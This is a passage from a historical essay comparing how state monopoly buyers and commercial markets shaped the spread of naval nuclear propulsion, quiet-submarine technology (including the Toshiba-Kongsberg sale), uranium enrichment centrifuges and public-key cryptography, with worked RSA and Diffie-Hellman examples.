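The United States has made two large exceptions. A 1958 agreement with Britain allowed the sale of one complete submarine propulsion plant, which the Royal Navy put into its first nuclear submarine, HMS *Dreadnought*. Britain then developed its own reactors, but the United States kept some control over transfers of the technology to other countries. When Canada considered buying British nuclear submarines in the late 1980s, the purchase required American consent.

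The other exception is AUKUS, the partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. Under the plan they published in 2023, Australia will buy three Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, with an option on two more, and will later build a new class designed with Britain. An agreement on sharing naval propulsion information took effect in January 2025, and a Pentagon review later that year left the plan in place. Australia has contributed money to American shipyards and sent people to train, but has not yet received a submarine. The main doubt is whether the two American yards can build enough of them. In 2025 they were completing about 1.2 Virginia-class boats a year, while the US Navy wanted two a year for itself.

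The US government, the yards' only home customer, made both decisions based on what it wanted from an ally. The yards did not need to find Britain or Australia, and could not have sold to them on their own initiative. The two transfers show that a single buyer does not always keep technology at home.

### The Walker ring

The most damaging leak of American submarine secrets came from inside the Navy. In October 1967 John Walker, a warrant officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarine force, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with the settings for an encryption machine and offered to sell more. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) describes how he later recruited a Navy friend, his brother and his son. The ring lasted until May 1985, when the FBI arrested him after his former wife reported him.

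The settings helped the Soviet Union read American naval messages. According to Wrubel, Moscow also learned from the ring's material that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. American naval sources quoted by Wicken said the material had also revealed the location of underwater listening equipment.

This was valuable intelligence, but little of it was know-how. Soviet designers learned from it that their submarines were too loud and roughly how the Americans heard them. Making quieter submarines was a separate problem, and the Soviet Union looked for part of the solution in the commercial market.

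### The sale to Leningrad

In late 1979 or early 1980, a Soviet trade organization called Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow, to buy machines for cutting large propellers. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. The Soviets insisted that the computers guiding the machines come from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, and that all the equipment be more capable than Western export rules allowed.

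Those rules came from the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), through which the United States and its allies had restricted trade with communist countries since 1950. The rules limited machines of this type to two axes. An axis is a direction in which a machine can move or turn its cutting tool or the workpiece. A machine that controls many axes at once can follow the twisted surface of a propeller blade. Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four MBP-110 milling machines, each two storeys high and able to control nine axes, for $17.4 million. The companies and their agents signed five contracts in 1981, covering the machines, the controllers, spare parts, servicing and a finder's fee for Wako Koeki. Wicken puts Kongsberg's share at about $2 million, while King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) gives $10.4 million.

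To get an export license, Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was shipping a two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad. Wrubel notes that this model did not appear in the company's sales brochures. Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were for less advanced machines. After the equipment reached Leningrad, Kongsberg employees restored it to its full capability, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The deliveries took place in 1983 and early 1984.

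Toshiba Machine also sold four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million under an April 1983 contract, this time without Kongsberg, and described them as drilling machines. The Soviet Union paid between $30 million and $39 million in all, depending on which figure for Kongsberg is right.

Neither government noticed. COCOM had no treaty and no power to punish members. Norway had six export licensing officials, and customs officers in both countries relied on the companies' paperwork. Kazuo Kumagai, who worked for Wako Koeki in Moscow, revealed the secret. He reportedly asked for money to keep quiet and wrote to COCOM in December 1985 when he did not get it.

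The machines were commercial products. Toshiba Machine listed the MBP-110 in its catalogue, and any yard that makes propellers for large merchant ships could use one. Kongsberg had been exporting controllers since the 1960s, mainly for shipbuilding, and sold about 30 percent of them to Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Leningrad was not its only illegal customer. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reports that a Norwegian police investigation found that 140 Kongsberg devices had reached the Soviet Union through other countries between 1974 and 1984.

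State ownership does not easily explain the behavior of Kongsberg's computer division. Kongsberg belonged to the Norwegian state and made missiles, but the division acted like a commercial exporter with too few sales. It sold to many customers and was close to bankruptcy, and Wicken thinks it needed any order it could get. Its engineers also tended to see the COCOM rules, which kept them from selling the advanced controllers they specialized in, as protection for American industry.

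### The penalties

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, or 12 percent of its exports. C. Itoh, the large trading house that handled the shipment and may not have known of the deception, lost the right to sell machine tools there for three months. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, as did the chairman and the president of its parent company.

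The criminal penalties were much lighter. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended sentences. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reports that the convictions were for parts and software, because prosecutors had run out of time to bring charges over the machines. Norway closed the Kongsberg subsidiary responsible for the sale, but a two-year limit on bringing charges also hampered its prosecutors, who had charged one of eight suspects, according to a chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987). Both countries then lengthened their time limits and prison terms.

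The US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports for up to five years. Toshiba's American sales were $2.6 billion in 1986, about 150 times the price of the nine-axis machines. But hundreds of American electronics companies lobbied against the ban because they feared it would hurt them more than Toshiba, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* describes. The final sanctions, in the National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988), were narrower. They stopped imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred US government agencies from buying from those companies or their parent companies.

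Because Toshiba had many customers, the United States could threaten a business far larger than the illegal sale, but many of those customers had reasons to defend the company. The threat also came too late to deter the sale, which a small group of managers at a subsidiary had already arranged. Toshiba said the parent company knew nothing about the deal.

### How much did the machines help?

The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale* cites a secret Pentagon assessment that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. Some American politicians claimed that the Toshiba machines alone had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level.

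The dates do not fit that claim well. Kumagai, who had been in Leningrad as an interpreter, said technicians did not finish installing and testing the machines until autumn 1984. The naval analyst Norman Polmar pointed out that the first submarine of the quiet Akula class had been launched by mid-1984, and thought it highly unlikely that the machines had contributed to it. The Japanese defense critic Hideo Aoki dated the improvement to around 1980. *The Third Battle* (Cote 2000), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, dates the start of "acoustic parity" to 1980.

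Soviet submarines had also been getting quieter for years. Norwegian defense researchers estimated that many small changes had halved their noise every three years since the second half of the 1960s. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction would take

3 × log₂(20) ≈ 13 years

so a trend that began in 1967 would have produced the whole reduction by about 1980, before Toshiba Machine had delivered anything. This is only a rough check, since the two claims may not measure noise in the same way, but it shows that no sudden breakthrough is needed to explain the improvement.

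The Soviet Union did not need foreign help with the theory either. Its own researchers published important articles on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974. American yards still did much of the work on submarine propellers by hand in the 1980s, and Norwegian experts concluded, apparently with American agreement, that Soviet craftsmen could make quiet ones by hand too. But handwork was slow, and the Soviet navy had about 300 submarines. The machines probably helped mainly by letting the yards make good propellers faster, which Polmar also expected to cause trouble in the long run.

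Some American officials continued to blame the sale. When Toshiba reported that its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983, a government source replied that the submarines had become silent only after the Japanese machines arrived (Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*). Officials later gave conflicting accounts of the timing. Navy Secretary John Lehman put much of the blame on Walker instead. That explanation is harder to rule out, because Walker started spying at about the time the long decline in noise began. Wicken adds that the Pentagon office in charge of technology security had a political motive for stressing the machines, because it was fighting attempts in Congress to loosen export controls and the affair helped its case.

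The sale is therefore good evidence that a commercial supplier will sell a useful military tool, even illegally. It is weak evidence that such a sale can close a gap in military technology, because the Soviet Union bought production capacity and seems to have supplied most of the knowledge itself.

### Submarines for export

Diesel-electric submarines run on batteries under water and recharge them with diesel engines, which need air. They are slower than nuclear submarines and cannot stay submerged nearly as long, but they have no reactor pumps and can be extremely quiet. In 1985 Norway's chief of defense judged that the best of them were already so quiet that navies would need something other than passive listening to find them.

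Many countries can buy a quiet submarine. The most successful Western example is the German Type 209, which entered service with Greece in 1971. It has been bought by the navies of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Egypt, Greece, India, Indonesia, Peru, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Venezuela. The German navy never bought it because it preferred smaller boats for the Baltic. Without a home customer, the yard in Kiel had to suit foreign buyers, and it offered the submarine in several sizes.

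Some buyers also learned to build submarines themselves. Turkey, Brazil, India and South Korea all had their first boats built in Germany and later ones at home, with German designs, components and training. South Korea went furthest. After building eight of its nine Type 209s, it sold an improved version to Indonesia and then designed a larger submarine of its own. In 2025 Canada shortlisted that design and a German one for its next submarine fleet.

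Australia bought a Swedish design and used it to build six Collins-class submarines in Adelaide. The submarines were noisier than Australia had expected, and it turned to the US Navy for help improving them, including their propellers. Buying a design and building it at home did not give Australia all the know-how it needed to make the submarines quiet.

### The market or the reactor?

Comparing a country's diesel-electric submarines with its nuclear ones is more useful than comparing a German yard with an American one. The two kinds of submarine differ in both their markets and their sensitivity, so the German-American comparison cannot show which matters more. Russia has sold its diesel-electric Kilo class to countries including Algeria, China, India, Iran and Vietnam. It has leased nuclear submarines to India but has never sold one. France has sold its Scorpène class to Chile, Malaysia,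 India and Brazil. It is also helping Brazil with a nuclear submarine, but only with the parts outside the reactor plant.

In both countries the state dominates the submarine industry, and diesel-electric boats spread while nuclear ones hardly did, so the number of home buyers cannot explain the difference. Many navies don't want nuclear submarines because they are much more expensive and harder to run. India, Brazil, Canada and Australia did want them, but each needed another government's permission or help. Governments are cautious partly because naval reactors can run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in nuclear weapons. They seem less worried about quietness itself, since they let their yards sell very quiet diesel-electric boats.

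Having a single buyer helps explain why the United States does not export diesel-electric submarines. The US Navy chose an all-nuclear attack fleet, and American yards have not completed a diesel-electric attack submarine for it since 1959. In 2001 President George W. Bush approved the sale of eight such submarines to Taiwan, but the yards had no current design to offer, and Germany and the Netherlands would not supply one. Taiwan never received the submarines, and in 2023 it launched its first domestically built submarine.

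## Uranium enrichment: government plants and commercial centrifuges

The highly enriched uranium that makes governments wary of exporting naval reactors comes from the same kind of plant as ordinary reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need only a small increase, much less than weapons require.

After the Second World War, two methods of enriching uranium developed under very different rules. The United States relied on gaseous diffusion, in enormous, secret government plants. West German researchers, and to some extent Dutch ones, worked on the gas centrifuge as a commercial product, and until 1960 the Germans published much of their work and sold their machines. Both methods make the same material, so comparing them should show how a government monopoly affects the spread of a technology. But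 the Soviet state developed the best early centrifuge, and governments themselves supplied other countries with some of the most sensitive technology, which complicates the comparison.

### A monopoly by law

The American monopoly rested on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress formally titled *An Act for the development and control of atomic energy*. It created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it more complete control than the Pentagon has over any weapons contractor. Only the Commission could lawfully own a plant able to make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time, though companies could run such plants under contract. The Commission also owned all fissionable material and paid private researchers for any they lawfully produced. No one could export the material or help to produce it abroad.

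During the war the government had used secrecy orders to withhold individual patents. Congress now banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or using it in weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. An inventor could still patent a device with other uses, but the patent did not cover its use for those two purposes.

Congress also created a category of information called restricted data. It covered everything about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Restricted data was secret until an official decided to release it, whereas other information became secret only if an official classified it. This closed the kind of gap through which Ufimtsev's radar theory reached the United States. The maximum penalty for passing restricted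 data to others with intent to injure the United States was death.

The Act also stopped the United States from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country, even Britain, its wartime partner. The ban was to last until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A contractor at an enrichment plant therefore could not sell enrichment technology abroad, and could publish only what the Commission released.

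The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* loosened these rules. Once the Commission decided that a type of facility was practical for industry, it could license private firms to own one for up to 40 years, provided that no foreigner controlled the firm. The Commission could also supply nuclear material to other countries and license firms to export reactors, under formal agreements for cooperation. But the government still owned all the enriched uranium in the country until 1964, so a power company could own a reactor but not its fuel. Restricted data also stayed secret by default.

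### The process the government did not need

American scientists had tried centrifuges during the war, but the trial machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project chose gaseous diffusion, which was very expensive but more reliable. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission had large diffusion plants that worked well and little reason to look for an alternative. In 1954 a committee recommended an orderly program of centrifuge development, but the Commission never carried it out, according to its staff paper *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), written when the subject had become urgent. The Commission did support a modest project at the University of Virginia, which cost $300,000 a year by 1960. Its production division still saw no need for more enrichment capacity for at least ten years, and more likely fifteen.

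A single buyer can therefore slow a technology in a way the usual argument leaves out. Here the buyer already had a process that met its needs and did not pay for a cheaper one, so the contractor's lack of interest in exports hardly mattered. American companies were more interested in the centrifuge. General Electric and Dow Chemical wanted to develop it without secrecy, and the Commission licensed a small New Mexico company, Thor-Westcliffe, to import seven German machines to study whether they could be profitable.

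In West Germany, universities in Bonn and Kiel, an institute in Aachen and the companies DEGUSSA and AEG were all working on the centrifuge. Wells (1960), in *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology*, a memorandum from the head of the Atomic Energy Commission's international division to the State Department, described the German work as unclassified and done almost entirely by private parties hoping for commercial returns. But the Commission's staff paper records that one of the main groups belonged to a nonprofit society supported by the federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia as well as private industry. The German work was not secret even though some of its funding was public, and public funding did not stop the spread of GPS either.

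The Germans and the Dutch did not want to adopt a process that the United States had chosen during a war. They were considering smaller plants, for which the centrifuge looked more competitive, and they hoped to end their dependence on American fuel. The Dutch were less open than the Germans about their work, which Wells thought was partly classified. Wells also noted that Dutch naval officers had discussed using the process to supply fuel for ships.

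The most important advance came from the Soviet Union, not from the American monopoly or the German market. After the war, the Soviets assigned centrifuge work to captured German and Austrian scientists, who solved many of the problems that had defeated the Manhattan Project. *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, a 2012 collection of documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, describes what followed. After Gernot Zippe, an Austrian member of the group, went home, the Commission brought him to Washington in 1957 to describe his work. The next year it hired him to reproduce the Soviet machine in Virginia. His project was unclassified, and the Commission circulated his progress reports. Meanwhile, one of his former colleagues was rebuilding the same machine for DEGUSSA.

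The Soviet government had a monopoly at least as strict as the US government's, but it lost a major technology by letting a few people leave. The centrifuge was also much easier to reproduce than a stealth aircraft. According to historical research summarized by the National Security Archive, the contractor Union Carbide used Zippe's work to get a small group of machines running efficiently within 15 months, with no more than 15 people.

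### What officials feared in 1960

By early 1960, Wells was warning that a production plant might soon be within reach of 20 to 30 countries if the technology developed as expected and stayed unclassified. General Electric estimated that a plant would cost $17 million to $24 million. A German centrifuge was already on sale, but fuel from a plant using it would have cost two to four times the Commission's price. No power company would have wanted such a plant, but a government seeking a bomb might not care about the price. Union Carbide reported that a small plant would be hard to detect.

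The Commission's director of classification worried that an unfriendly country such as China might one day buy centrifuges on the open market. That August, at a closed hearing of Congress's atomic energy committee, the Commission's chairman, John McCone, joked that the process might be within the capacity of "a group of Chicago gangsters." He also named Japan, Israel, Egypt and Argentina as possible problems.

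Union Carbide estimated how long different countries would need to produce material for a weapon, and revised its figures in 1964. The National Security Archive reports both sets:

| Type of country | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate, no knowledge of American work | 1964 estimate, with such knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
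| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Unable to do it | 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The 1964 figures amount to an official estimate of how long secrecy about American work would delay other countries. The estimated delay was about three years for an industrial country and about two for an intermediate one. These were engineers' forecasts, and the changes between 1960 and 1964 show how uncertain they were. But they suggest that the Commission's own contractor expected secrecy to delay a capable country rather than stop it.

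According to Burr's *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (2015), Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from the German firm Sartorius in 1954, but the Allied powers still occupying West Germany blocked the sale at American request. Brazil got the machines a few years later, once West Germany could decide for itself. At the 1960 hearing, the Commission's classification director assured the committee that the Brazilians did not know how to make centrifuges. Senator Albert Gore Sr. was skeptical and asked, "Do you mean Brazil is incapable of reproducing something she has purchased?" The director said yes. He wanted the Germans to stop exporting both the machines and knowledge about them.

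The sale does not seem to have led to a weapon, and American officials thought Brazil would need many years to make enough material for one with three laboratory machines. Like buyers of the F-35, Brazil received the machines without learning how to make them.

### An unwritten agreement

The United States could classify its own centrifuge work, but Wells pointed out that this would achieve little if the Germans continued to publish theirs. He wrote that there might be no point in keeping American work secret if the Germans and the Dutch refused to cooperate. When several countries have a technology, the effectiveness of one government's restrictions on its own firms depends on what the other governments restrict.

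Secretary of State Christian Herter complained to the German foreign minister in March 1960 that West Germany was exporting centrifuges as a "normal commercial operation." The minister promised to stop the exports. The Americans then asked that West Germany and the Netherlands also classify new developments in the technology and control sales of equipment.

Burr's documents record several objections, some of them from Americans. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, expected German companies to suspect that Washington was protecting its monopoly of reactor fuel, and thought they might "tell both the German [Government] and us to go to hell." German firms might also demand compensation for investments that secrecy made worthless. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and the German diplomat Karl Carstens worried that its neighbors might conclude that secret nuclear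 research was weapons research.

Wilhelm Groth, the Bonn scientist who had helped the Brazilians, told the Commission that he preferred industrial secrecy to state secrecy because he thought state secrecy would discourage research and investment. He did not mind keeping his methods from competitors, but he did not want a government deciding who could use them.

McCone doubted that secrecy would last. He told Congress that industrial countries such as Switzerland could develop the centrifuge if they chose, but that control was "worth trying." He also suggested selling American reactor fuel so cheaply that other countries would not bother to enter the business. That would have used a dominant supplier's commercial power to slow the spread of the technology. Burr notes that it would not have stopped a government that wanted weapons.

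An American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found the Germans more willing to classify their research than it had expected. Their main condition was that Britain and the Netherlands do the same, because they could not legally classify information about work that was unclassified in either country. The Dutch also agreed in principle. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, pointed out that the Germans had already published a great deal, but he thought control might still work because they had not released some practical know-how. The British, who had classified their own research, were less hopeful because they thought the published information might be enough to build an inefficient plant.

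The talks were supposed to be secret, but within weeks the trade publication *Nucleonics Week* had an accurate account of them. In October, front-page articles in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* reported to a much larger audience that a cheaper way to make a bomb might exist. The West German government announced that it was classifying the work and blamed American pressure. The Dutch set up their own classification system in early 1961. As a result, the four governments had an informal understanding, later known as the "gentlemen's agreement."

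The effects of restriction are easier to separate from those of the market in this episode than in most. Between 1959 and 1961, Germany changed the law on what companies could publish and export, but the companies' commercial hopes stayed the same and the government was no closer to being their only customer. By the end of 1966, no more than 600 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge work, compared with about 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But secrecy applied mainly to new work, and a Commission task force concluded around January 1967 that a country might still make significant progress from unclassified information.

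### Urenco and the Khan network

Secrecy did not end commercial interest in the centrifuge. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to develop it together, and their consortium, Urenco, went on to sell enrichment to power companies in many countries. Its customers receive enriched uranium but not the technology that makes it. Urenco also restricts pictures of its plants. When the National Security Archive published a photograph of the inside of the Dutch plant from an international agency's image bank, Urenco had it taken down and refused permission to use it because the company's security office objected.

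Urenco's technology spread through theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco and stole centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s, about 15 years after the four governments reached their understanding. Khan and his associates also needed dual-use equipment, so they built secret networks to buy it from foreign suppliers. Within a few years Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. The United States and its allies tried to slow the program, but the National Security Archive calls the effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first.

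The network then began selling equipment and designs to Iran in the 1980s, and its other customers included North Korea and Libya. Scholars disagree about how much this helped Iran. Burr contrasts the historian Feroz Khan, who thinks it gave Iran a head start, with the physicist Scott Kemp, who argues that Iran could have developed its program more effectively with simpler Soviet-type centrifuges. If Kemp is right, buying the more advanced technology may have held Iran back.

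Commercial demand for fuel contributed to the spread by creating an industry with plants, subcontractors and many employees, from which Khan could steal designs. Suppliers of dual-use equipment also had ordinary business reasons to sell it, as Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg did in the submarine case. But the designs were secret when Khan took them, and his theft from a controlled program did much more to spread weapons than the German firms' open sales before 1960.

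Government programs were vulnerable to theft as well. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on gaseous diffusion for the Manhattan Project, passed information about it to the Soviet Union. The Khan case is therefore weak evidence that a state monopoly would have kept the centrifuge safe.

### Help from governments

In 1960, American officials worried that China might buy centrifuges, but they did not know that the Soviet Union had already given it enrichment technology. Kroenig's book *Exporting the Bomb* dates Soviet transfers of sensitive nuclear technology to China from 1958 to 1960. They ended when the two countries split. The classification director had assumed that gaseous diffusion would be out of China's reach for many years, but China used uranium from a diffusion plant in its first nuclear test, in October 1964.

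No firm stood to profit from this. A government that owned everything and allowed no private sales gave one of its most sensitive technologies to an ally because doing so suited its policy at the time. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all had diffusion plants, although there had never been a commercial market for diffusion equipment. More countries eventually acquired centrifuges, but commercial development may not be the reason. Centrifuge plants are smaller and cheaper than diffusion plants and use far less electricity, so more governments could have afforded them whoever had developed the machines.

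The political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined why governments give other countries "sensitive" nuclear help, meaning assistance with enriching uranium, separating plutonium or designing warheads rather than ordinary help with power reactors. His article *Exporting the Bomb* (2009), which preceded the book, used a new data set of transfers of this technology. The data covered 1951 to 2000, according to Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008).

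Kroenig found that a supplier's strategic position mattered most in decisions to share nuclear technology. The data did not support the conventional explanation, that a poor country with the technology might sell it for hard currency. In a talk published by the Cato Institute, Kroenig (2010) explained why strategic position matters. A state that could invade the recipient loses freedom of action when the recipient gets a bomb, while a state too weak to invade loses much less. Governments are more likely to help countries they could not attack, especially if the two share an enemy that the new weapon would constrain. They are less likely to help if they depend on a superpower for protection, because the superpowers oppose the spread of nuclear weapons almost everywhere.

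France's help to Israel from 1959 to 1965 fits this reasoning well. France had no plans to invade Israel, and both countries regarded Egypt as an enemy. In a review of Kroenig's book, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) agrees that the archives largely support the French case, but he is less convinced by the Pakistani one. He objects that Kroenig treats states as single actors with consistent aims. It is unclear how far Khan was carrying out Pakistani policy. A sum too small to matter to a government can still tempt an individual, and comparing national incomes would miss that motive.

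Wellerstein's criticism limits what the finding can show about markets. The data also come from a period when most governments already restricted these technologies. If those restrictions had stopped most sales made purely for money, the remaining transfers would mainly be ones governments wanted for strategic reasons. The lack of an economic effect therefore does not show that private firms would have held back if free to sell. The finding does show that governments shared technology for strategic reasons, as the United States did when it sold Britain a submarine reactor.

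In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) argued that states receiving sensitive assistance were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Bowen, Tariq and Weisfeiler reanalyzed the evidence with broader measures of each state's capacity, including a standard index of national capability, and found that the result no longer held. Capable states may both attract help and be able to build a bomb without it. This criticism does not address Kroenig's account of the suppliers' motives.

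### Civilian cooperation

Most nuclear trade involves reactors, fuel and training rather than enrichment plants, and the 1954 Act rested on the hope that governments could share these safely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) tested that hope with data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programs and to complete them, especially when they faced security threats. This was true even of seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann argues that civilian programs build knowledge that a government can later use for weapons, which makes a weapons program more tempting.

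A government already thinking about a bomb has more reason to ask for civilian help, so some of the association may exist because the ambition led to the agreement. Fuhrmann's article drew a published exchange the following year, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). A later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that although civilian programs give countries more technical ability, they also have political effects that discourage weapons development. Other governments watch such countries more closely, and a country that depends on nuclear trade has more to lose from sanctions.

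*Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same set of agreements to study why countries offer civilian nuclear help. It found that suppliers mostly wanted to strengthen allies, court the enemies of their enemies or, if they were democracies, support other democracies. Concern about the spread of nuclear weapons had little apparent influence. Even the reactor trade, where companies do earn money, therefore largely followed foreign policy.

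*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) gives commerce a larger role. When many suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against each other and obtain technology that a single supplier might have refused. The great powers try to prevent this by limiting what suppliers may sell, and they are most successful when they are not intense rivals themselves. The events of 1960 are consistent with this account. Washington could persuade three friendly governments to stop a competitive trade in centrifuges before it had properly begun, but it had no such influence over Moscow.

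## Public-key cryptography: one invention made in secret and in the open

Governments can control the factories and skilled workers needed to make a gas centrifuge, but a competent reader can learn an encryption method from a few pages of mathematics. In the 1970s, staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and researchers at two American universities independently invented the same methods of public-key cryptography. The Americans published theirs almost at once, while the British kept theirs secret until 1997. Because both groups invented the same thing, this case comes closer than the history of any weapon to showing what difference an inventor's employer makes.

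Until then, cryptography had been close to a defense monopsony. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) describe the market after the Second World War as almost entirely military. A few companies made cipher equipment, but they sold it mainly to governments, and most American manufacturers worked under exclusive government contracts.

### How public keys work

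An ordinary cipher depends on a key, a secret number that the sender and recipient must both have. They cannot safely send the key over the line they are trying to protect, so someone has to carry it. According to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, banks once used vetted dispatch riders with padlocked briefcases, and the US government moved tons of key material around the world every day. The number of keys grows quickly with the number of users. If each pair needs its own key, 1,000 users need 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500 keys.

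Singh explains the solution with padlocks. Bob hands out open padlocks but keeps the only key. Anyone can use one to lock a message in a box and send it to him, but only he can open it. In the mathematical version, the padlock is a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and Bob's key is a private key that decrypts it.

The best-known method is RSA, named after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). With very small primes it works like this:

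1. The recipient picks two primes, 11 and 17, and multiplies them to get N = 187.
2. The recipient works out (11 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 160 and picks a number e that shares no factor with 160, such as 7. The public key is N = 187 and e = 7.
3. The recipient finds a number d for which e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 160. Since 7 × 23 = 161, d is 23, which stays secret.
4. To send the message 42, the sender calculates 42⁷ and divides by 187. The remainder, 15, is the encrypted message.
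5. The recipient calculates 15²³ and divides by 187. The remainder is 42.

An eavesdropper knows 187, 7 and 15, but needs 160 to find d, and needs the two primes to find 160. Splitting 187 into 11 and 17 is easy, but the task becomes far harder when the primes have hundreds of digits. The recipient can also create a digital signature by applying d to a message of their own. Anyone can then reverse the calculation with the public key, which shows that the message came from the holder of the private key.

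A second method, Diffie-Hellman key exchange, lets two people agree on a secret number by exchanging public messages. Suppose both know the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder of 3⁴ divided by 17, which is 13. The other secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷ divided by 17, which is 11. The first then calculates 11⁴ and the second calculates 13⁷. When they divide by 17, both get a remainder of 4, which they can use as a key for an ordinary cipher.

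### The secret invention

James Ellis worked in the part of GCHQ that protects the British government's communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, his internal account from 1987, he recalls that the armed forces found it hard to manage their keys, but everyone assumed that secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody looked for an alternative. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author had proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the callers shared no secret, because the recipient took part in the encryption.

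Ellis proved in 1970 that the same approach could work for ordinary messages. He imagined three enormous tables that everyone, including an eavesdropper, could own. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result. The sender uses that result and the second table to encrypt the message. The recipient then decrypts it with the third table and the original secret number. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper cannot work backwards to recover the message. Ellis did not know how to replace the tables with a practical calculation, and he thought he knew too little number theory to find one.

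Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who joined GCHQ in 1973, found a method of public-key encryption that November. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a version of RSA in which the encryption exponent e always equals the modulus N. Cocks estimated that encrypting takes about (log N)² or (log N)³ steps, while an eavesdropper needs about N^(1/4). For a 100-digit N, encrypting takes at most about 12 million steps and eavesdropping about 10²⁵. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor numbers, so users now need much longer keys. Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, wrote up a related method in January 1974 and later simplified it into what is now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

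Singh reports that Cocks and Williamson each found a solution less than an hour after hearing Ellis's idea. Almost four years passed between Ellis's proof and Cocks's note, so most of the delay at GCHQ came before the problem reached someone who could solve it. Outside GCHQ, the MIT group had developed RSA ten months after Diffie and Hellman first presented the general idea at a conference. This is a single comparison, and luck may have played a part, but secrecy does limit how many people can hear about a problem.

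Secrecy also limited who could check the work. Williamson (1976), in *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, admitted that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he could not prove his method secure, and he wished for help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell (1999), in *Going to war over prime numbers*, points out that an academic could have asked the best mathematicians in the world.

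### The open invention

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked at Stanford University without access to classified research. They described the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976, and that November they published "New Directions in Cryptography," which introduced their key exchange and digital signatures. In an interview with *Communications of the ACM*, Hellman credits the underlying concept to Ralph Merkle, who became his student. *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to *Stanford Magazine*'s "Keeping Secrets" (2014).

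| Idea | At GCHQ | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 |
| The RSA method | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Key exchange | Williamson, written up in simple form in August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |
| Digital signatures | None known | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

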